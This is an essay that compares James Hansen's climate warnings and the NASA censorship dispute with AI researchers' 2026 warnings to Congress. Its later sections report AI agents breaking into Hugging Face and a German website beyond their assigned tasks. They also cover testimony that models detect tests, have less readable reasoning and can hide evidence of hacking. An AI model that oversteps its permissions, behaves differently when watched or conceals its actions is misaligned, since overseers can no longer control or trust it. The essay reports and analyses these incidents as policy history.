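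On 29 January 2006 Andrew Revkin reported the restrictions in the New York Times. The Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, Sherwood Boehlert, then wrote to NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, that the agency was "clearly doing something wrong" (AIP, *Boehlert Seeks Policy Clarification Regarding NASA Climate Scientists*, 2006). Griffin issued a statement on scientific openness within a week. Deutsch resigned a few days later, according to a second Revkin story cited in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NASA Reaches for Muzzle as Renowned Climate Scientist Speaks Out*. His university had said he never graduated, although his résumé listed a degree.

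Griffin announced a new policy on 30 March that allows NASA scientists to tell reporters about their work and the conclusions they draw from it, provided they notify a supervisor and make clear when they are giving personal views. Press officers may edit a news release for style but may not change the scientific data. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, called the policy imperfect but a model for other agencies.

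### What the investigations found

The Inspector General's investigators concluded that the press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science from late 2004 to early 2006. In one case, scientists drafted a news release saying the 2005 ozone hole was larger than the one in 2004 and the fifth largest on record. The press office changed the opening to say the hole was smaller than in previous years. Reporters then asked one of the scientists why the hole was shrinking.

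Senior press officials said they had changed or delayed releases because there were too many and the drafts were poor. The investigators did not believe them, partly because of an email to Mould and Acosta from the head of public affairs at Goddard Space Flight Center, the larger NASA centre to which GISS belongs, confirming the two men's instructions to monitor Hansen. Both men said they never received it, but investigators found it on Acosta's computer, with evidence that someone had read it on his BlackBerry and forwarded it. The computer evidence was inconclusive about whether Mould had received it. The investigators also concluded that Deutsch had probably turned NPR away on Acosta's orders, which Acosta denied.

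But the investigators found no credible evidence that the White House or NASA's leaders had directed the press office. That finding is limited because the White House science office never responded to their requests for further interviews. They also found that NASA had not interfered with the research itself, which its scientists continued to publish in journals. Hansen suspected that budget cuts were punishment, but the investigators found no sign of this, and spending at GISS had risen from $7.5 million in 2003 to $11.8 million in 2006.

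The Democratic majority on the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform went further in its 2007 report, *Political Interference with Climate Change Science Under the Bush Administration*, which alleged "a systematic effort to manipulate climate change science". Its best evidence came from outside NASA. A press officer at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's weather and ocean agency, told the committee's staff that he had to send requests for climate interviews to the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which could refuse them.

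White House officials were also still editing testimony. In 2006 Tom Karl, who had found the bias in GISS's American temperature record, wrote in draft testimony that human influences "dominated" modern climate change, and the White House changed the word to "affected". OMB deleted another sentence, in which Karl said there was a greater than 95 percent chance that humans were largely responsible for many recent changes. A reviewer asked whether that was "his personal opinion" or the administration's position.

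### Was Hansen silenced?

The oversight committee split along party lines over its report (AIP, 2007). In *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2007), Republicans replied that the majority had no evidence of interference with anyone's research. They said the White House had been doing its job by reviewing policy statements, and that a Commerce Department scientist had the final say over the government's main climate science reports. Deutsch told the committee in March 2007, "I never censored Dr. Hansen" (AIP, 2007). At the same hearing, Representative Darrell Issa called Hansen "an advocate for limiting the debate" (World Socialist Web Site, 2007, citing the New York Times).

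The argument about policy has some merit. A president needs to be able to set the administration's position, and Hansen accepted this in 1989. His San Francisco lecture mixed findings about sea level with a view of how soon emissions had to slow, and the Inspector General thought it reasonable that NASA would have to answer questions about it. The director of Goddard supported Hansen's interviews but advised him to keep to the science. None of this justifies altering the science in a news release, or writing first-person statements for a witness who disagrees with them.

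John Theon, who had once overseen climate research at NASA, wrote in 2009 that Hansen "was never muzzled". Theon had retired in the 1990s, so he had no first-hand knowledge of the later dispute, but his claim has some support. Hansen gave about 20 interviews between December 2005 and February 2006, including one to the television programme *60 Minutes* and eventually one to NPR. Officials tried to restrict him and largely failed. Less famous scientists had fewer ways to resist, and some told the investigators they had censored themselves or given up on news releases.

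### Federal climate scientists since 2025

The White House kept its power to review testimony. In 2019 it refused to approve a State Department analyst's written statement on climate change because the science did not match the Trump administration's views, although he still spoke at the hearing, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Testimony on climate raises fuss* (2019).

Trump's second administration has also cut the institutions where such scientists work. In April 2025 NASA told GISS staff it was ending the lease on their New York building, and they began working from home while the agency looked for other space. The administration proposed cutting NASA's Earth science budget for 2026 by about half, though Congress kept most of the money. Goldman (2026), in *Attacks on Science, Who's Behind Them, and Their Harm*, told senators in September 2026 that nearly 95,000 science employees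 had left the federal government since January 2025, about 10,000 of them with doctorates. NOAA lost more than 1,800 people in the first six months. Goldman heads the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against these policies. The larger figure covers every field of science and does not separate out people who left because of something they had said.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI researchers at private companies have faced a different kind of pressure, mostly from contracts. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed,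 so outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, and expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Hansen also took a risk when he spoke to the New York Times, but NASA could not take back money he had already earned.

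OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by a provision he had not known about. Piper then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises not to disparage it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo kept his equity. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses and said that those who had signed were free to raise safety concerns.

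In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent body. They also wanted protection for employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, which many of the dangers of AI don't involve.

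The last request is the hardest for a company to accept because it leaves an employee to judge when the other channels have failed, and a leak about a dangerous model could help someone copy or misuse it. The signatories acknowledged part of this problem by saying that companies had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets.

### What the law protects

Civil servants have stronger legal rights to speak than Hansen's troubles might suggest. A 1912 law guarantees federal employees the right to give information to Congress. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed a month before OMB edited Hansen's testimony, prohibits retaliation against those who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In 2012 Congress extended the act to cover some reports of scientific censorship.

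But these laws do not give a scientist control over an agency's official testimony. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs. In 1989 Hansen had more immediate protection from Gore, who promised "the Congressional equivalent of World War III" if anyone retaliated against him. The legal safeguards have weakened since 2025. Trump dismissed the head of the office that investigates reprisals against whistleblowers, and the board that hears federal employees' appeals had too few members to decide cases for much of that year.

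Employees of AI companies have no comparable general right. The First Amendment restricts only governments, so a private employer can usually dismiss someone for public criticism. A former employee can speak more freely but must still keep trade secrets. A 2016 federal law lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation. The exception does not cover giving the secret to a newspaper or reporting a danger that breaks no law.

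California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, fills part of the gap. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. It also bars these developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

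The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an alarmed engineer on another team may not qualify. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the law does not mention Congress or the press. A warning like Hansen's in 1988, that a long-term danger was growing, might also be too general to count as "specific".

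The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers to Congress as well as regulators, and would stop companies from making them sign those rights away. Neither chamber had voted on the bill by the end of 2025, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

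Even under that act, outside experts might be unable to check an AI researcher's warning as they could check Hansen's. GISS published its data and methods, so Karl could find the bias in its temperature record and other scientists could argue about Hansen's 99 percent figure. An AI researcher's best evidence may be a confidential test of an unreleased model. The law may let the researcher show the results to an official, but outside experts could check them only if the company agreed to release them or a government forced it to.

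## How do AI researchers' warnings to Congress compare with Hansen's?

Hansen showed the Senate a century of temperature readings and argued that the effect he was warning about was already visible in them. The AI researchers who warned Congress in September 2026 relied on forecasts and a few recent incidents, and their field was more divided than climate science was in 1988. But they expected the danger within years rather than decades, and some heads of the companies they criticised agreed that development should slow down.

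### Who makes the comparison

Greg Colbourn, who wants a halt to the development of advanced AI, made the comparison explicitly on 26 November 2024, when he equated Hansen's testimony with some of the Senate's 2023 AI hearings. He was commenting on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, in Eevee's thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024), about a group that campaigns for such a halt. Another user, Matrice Jacobine, had argued that AI safety lacked the scientific consensus behind climate activism, so blockading an AI company was like staging a climate protest in the mid-19th century. Colbourn thought the late 1980s were a better match for the level of scientific agreement, but that the 2040s were the right match for how close catastrophe was.

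Climate writers have compared the dangers of AI and climate change more generally. Bill McKibben (2026), in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, was struck that AI company leaders supported slowing their own research, and says nothing similar happened in forty years of the climate fight. He credited local opposition to data centres and "the courage of a few kids in the AI industry". The futurist Alex Steffen (2026), in *Is AI digital coal?*, sees strong parallels, including hidden risks that escalate quickly and politicians who deny them. He thinks the analogy fails on motive, because some people in AI can profit from frightening forecasts, whereas Exxon did not boast in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps.

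*Notes from the other existential risk*, a summer 2026 newsletter essay by someone who has long worked on climate, points to other differences. Billions of people emit carbon, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, which might make AI easier to restrain. But nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer, as some do of AI, so the case for restraint is harder to make for AI. In *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, the climate journalist Amy Westervelt (2026) objects to calling avoidable outcomes inevitable, a habit she finds in both debates.

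### The hearing of July 2023

On 25 July 2023 three AI researchers testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Yoshua Bengio (2023) told senators in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that he had revised his estimate of when AI would match humans' broad mental abilities, as had Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Researchers had once thought AI would take decades or centuries to reach that level. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted a mandatory kill switch for AI systems that broke into other computers or copied themselves.

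Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Congress that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would give such help. Amodei's forecast is harder to check than Hansen's scenarios because it concerned what AI would make possible, and because his own company made the assessment.

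### Coxon's resignation

The warnings of September 2026 followed incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that OpenAI agents had also hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. She found Congress preoccupied with other matters, and the Senate was in recess until 14 September.

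Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but admitted their fear in private.

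According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under and said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He did not call the work fake. NDTV quotes him as saying that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

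Some of his colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about superintelligence, AI better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning it. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

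The post had more than 150 million views on X within two days, though a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. An article in Fortune (2026) on why it spread counts at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had already said much the same. Hansen's message also drew little notice when he testified in 1986 and 1987, until he repeated it during a drought.

### The Sanders briefing and Kokotajlo's testimony

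Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. Hinton attended and warned as he left that perhaps one year remained to set limits, according to Fourlis's HuffPost Greece article *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Artificial Intelligence", 2026). The other invited speakers were Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* notes that Sanders scheduled no one from the AI companies, whereas the Senate's 2023 forums had included their executives. Privacy may have let senators ask franker questions, but unlike Hansen's hearing, the briefing left no public transcript for other experts to criticise.

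The closest counterpart to Hansen's testimony came on 30 September 2026, when Daniel Kokotajlo testified in public to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and ran a small research group called the AI Futures Project. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), the text of his five-minute statement, warns mainly about automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. He said AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and guessed that they had about a 50 percent chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. Humans, he said, would then resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on those AIs to explain what was going on.

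His main evidence was the Hugging Face break-in. He said the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and went ahead anyway, although they had apparently had some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. He expected such behaviour to become harder to notice. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will act elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, but he said this was becoming less informative. He also said models were getting good enough at hacking to cover up evidence of what they had done.

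Kokotajlo proposed far more transparency and a shift of computing power away from AI research. He complained that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had only six days on the premises. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each devoted about half of their computing power to AI research. He suggested reducing that share to something like 10 percent, and said the rest could go to safety research or to cheaper services for customers.

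### Point by point

| | Hansen, June 1988 | AI researchers, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Measured warming and model projections | Incidents with current models and forecasts about later ones |
| Expert agreement | Strong on the greenhouse effect, weaker on whether its warming was already detectable | Weak on both the size and the timing of the danger |
| Financial interest | Government salary | Varies: some work for AI companies, others have left or never did |
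| Industry | Companies later organised against emission limits | Several chief executives support slowing down, but some industry money opposes state rules |
| Speed | Decades | Possibly a few years |
| Request | Better climate models and observations | Transparency, less computing power for AI research, possibly a temporary ban |

The two warnings differ most in their evidence. Hansen had measurements of the dangerous quantity itself, temperature, and his argument was about whether the rise exceeded chance and what had caused it. AI researchers can measure how capable models are becoming, but a capable model is dangerous only if someone misuses it or it acts against its makers' wishes. The incidents bear on the second possibility by showing that agents sometimes do what nobody asked them to do, which is roughly detection. Attribution, or establishing the cause, is harder. *Notes from the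 other existential risk* records the rival explanation that the Hugging Face break-in was just a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off. Better test procedures would prevent a repeat if that is the main cause, but if the cause lies in how companies train models, more capable models could do the same thing with worse results.

The AI researchers' probabilities also have a weaker basis than Hansen's 99 percent, which anyone could recalculate from published temperatures. Kokotajlo called his 50 percent a personal guess. It could be misread in the same way as Hansen's figure, because it refers to the automation of research and not to a catastrophe. Hubinger's 10 percent refers to extinction, and a careless reader could confuse the two.

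Expert opinion on AI risk is divided. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. That is a high probability for such a disaster, but it is far from a consensus that the disaster is coming. In 2023 LeCun called the idea that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous", while Bengio and Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, regard it as a serious risk. Climate scientists in 1988 were arguing from physics that they had mostly settled, whereas Kokotajlo himself said that alignment was more like psychology than engineering.

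This disagreement is more harmful because AI is expected to advance quickly. Climate scientists took seven years after Hansen's testimony to jointly conclude that human influence on the climate was discernible. If AI researchers took as long to agree, they would do so in 2033, well after the date by which Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance of automated research.

Hansen's request was also much smaller. In his 1988 oral statement, he asked only for better models and more observations, which senators could support without restricting any industry. Kokotajlo's call for transparency is the nearest equivalent, because it would produce information. His proposed limit on computing power is more like an emissions cap, because it would cost companies money and slow their main project.

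### What sceptics say

A warning that AI could end the world also implies that the companies building it have something enormously powerful to sell. Coxon anticipated the charge of commercial motive by writing that his post was "not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on his resignation, reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and says he has nothing to gain from its valuation. That is a good defense of Coxon, but Hubinger and Marks still work at Anthropic. Colbourn suggests that people who build AI have a reason to understate the danger, since they are causing it. Both motives are plausible, so neither is much evidence about whether the warning is true.

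The industry's position is just as mixed. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all backed the idea of slowing frontier AI development. Yet The Next Web reports that OpenAI was asking Congress for national rules based on requirements it said it already met, while a political committee funded by OpenAI's president spent money to oppose state regulation. Fossil fuel companies funded doubt about climate science, but an AI company can accept the science on AI risk and still try to shape the law in its favour.

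Alarming forecasts can also damage the forecaster's credibility. A senior House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that Coxon was wrong and that people who brought extreme predictions usually damaged their own standing. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that runaway self-improvement was months away. Jacobine worried that if no disaster came, people would discount later warnings. Colbourn was willing to accept that risk, and replied that there might be no disaster because people had acted on the warning. He may be right, but his reply makes such a warning hard to test. Hansen avoided this problem by publishing separate projections for different levels of emissions, so that later scientists could check his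 model whatever governments did.

*Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues that policymakers can't know whether the experts who warn of catastrophe or those who dismiss it are right. It compares the warnings to earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a dangerous black hole, though it accepts that governments should not ignore potential risks. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists could point out that cosmic rays with energies higher than the collider's had been hitting the Earth for billions of years without harm, while AI developers have no similar evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

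In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell answer the demand for more proof. They agree that evidence should guide policy, but argue that requiring a high standard of proof before any regulation favours delay, as it did for tobacco and fossil fuels. That standard is especially hard to meet for AI because the companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to publish. So they want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document risks and report incidents. The case of the German website supports their point. The Next Web reports that two outside researchers discovered the agents' activity by searching the internet, after every monitoring system had missed it. The argument strongly supports Kokotajlo's first proposal, but it lends less support to his second or to a ban, because those would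 have to rest on a judgment about the danger itself.

### What Congress and the White House did

Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Solender found wide support for the idea, although some members feared the committee would take work from existing ones. House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four days of business left before the November elections.

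The break-ins did more to prompt the main bills. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to build in an off switch that a human can activate. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a law firm's briefing dated the day Coxon resigned, describes the bill as a response to hacks by rogue models. In August, Sanders cited the Hugging Face break-in and a similar one by a Meta model when he asked companies to pause development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) shows that he announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, which was five days before Coxon's post.

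Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the bill on 23 September. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. A narrower bill had better-placed sponsors. Semafor reports that the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. But *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found no general agreement by mid-September.

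So the break-ins prompted the bills, and Coxon's post got many more politicians talking about the subject. The drought played a similar part in 1988, but a single drought was poor evidence of global warming, as Hansen himself said, whereas the break-ins are direct evidence of how AI agents can behave.

On 29 September, the day before Kokotajlo testified, companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. The companies have deadlines for hiring outside auditors. If these auditors get better access than METR had, they could provide some of the transparency Kokotajlo wanted.

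Kokotajlo told the senators that the companies were talking about slowing down without doing it, and he wanted the government to intervene. He said the senators could tell a real slowdown from a public relations exercise by whether progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI measurably slowed.
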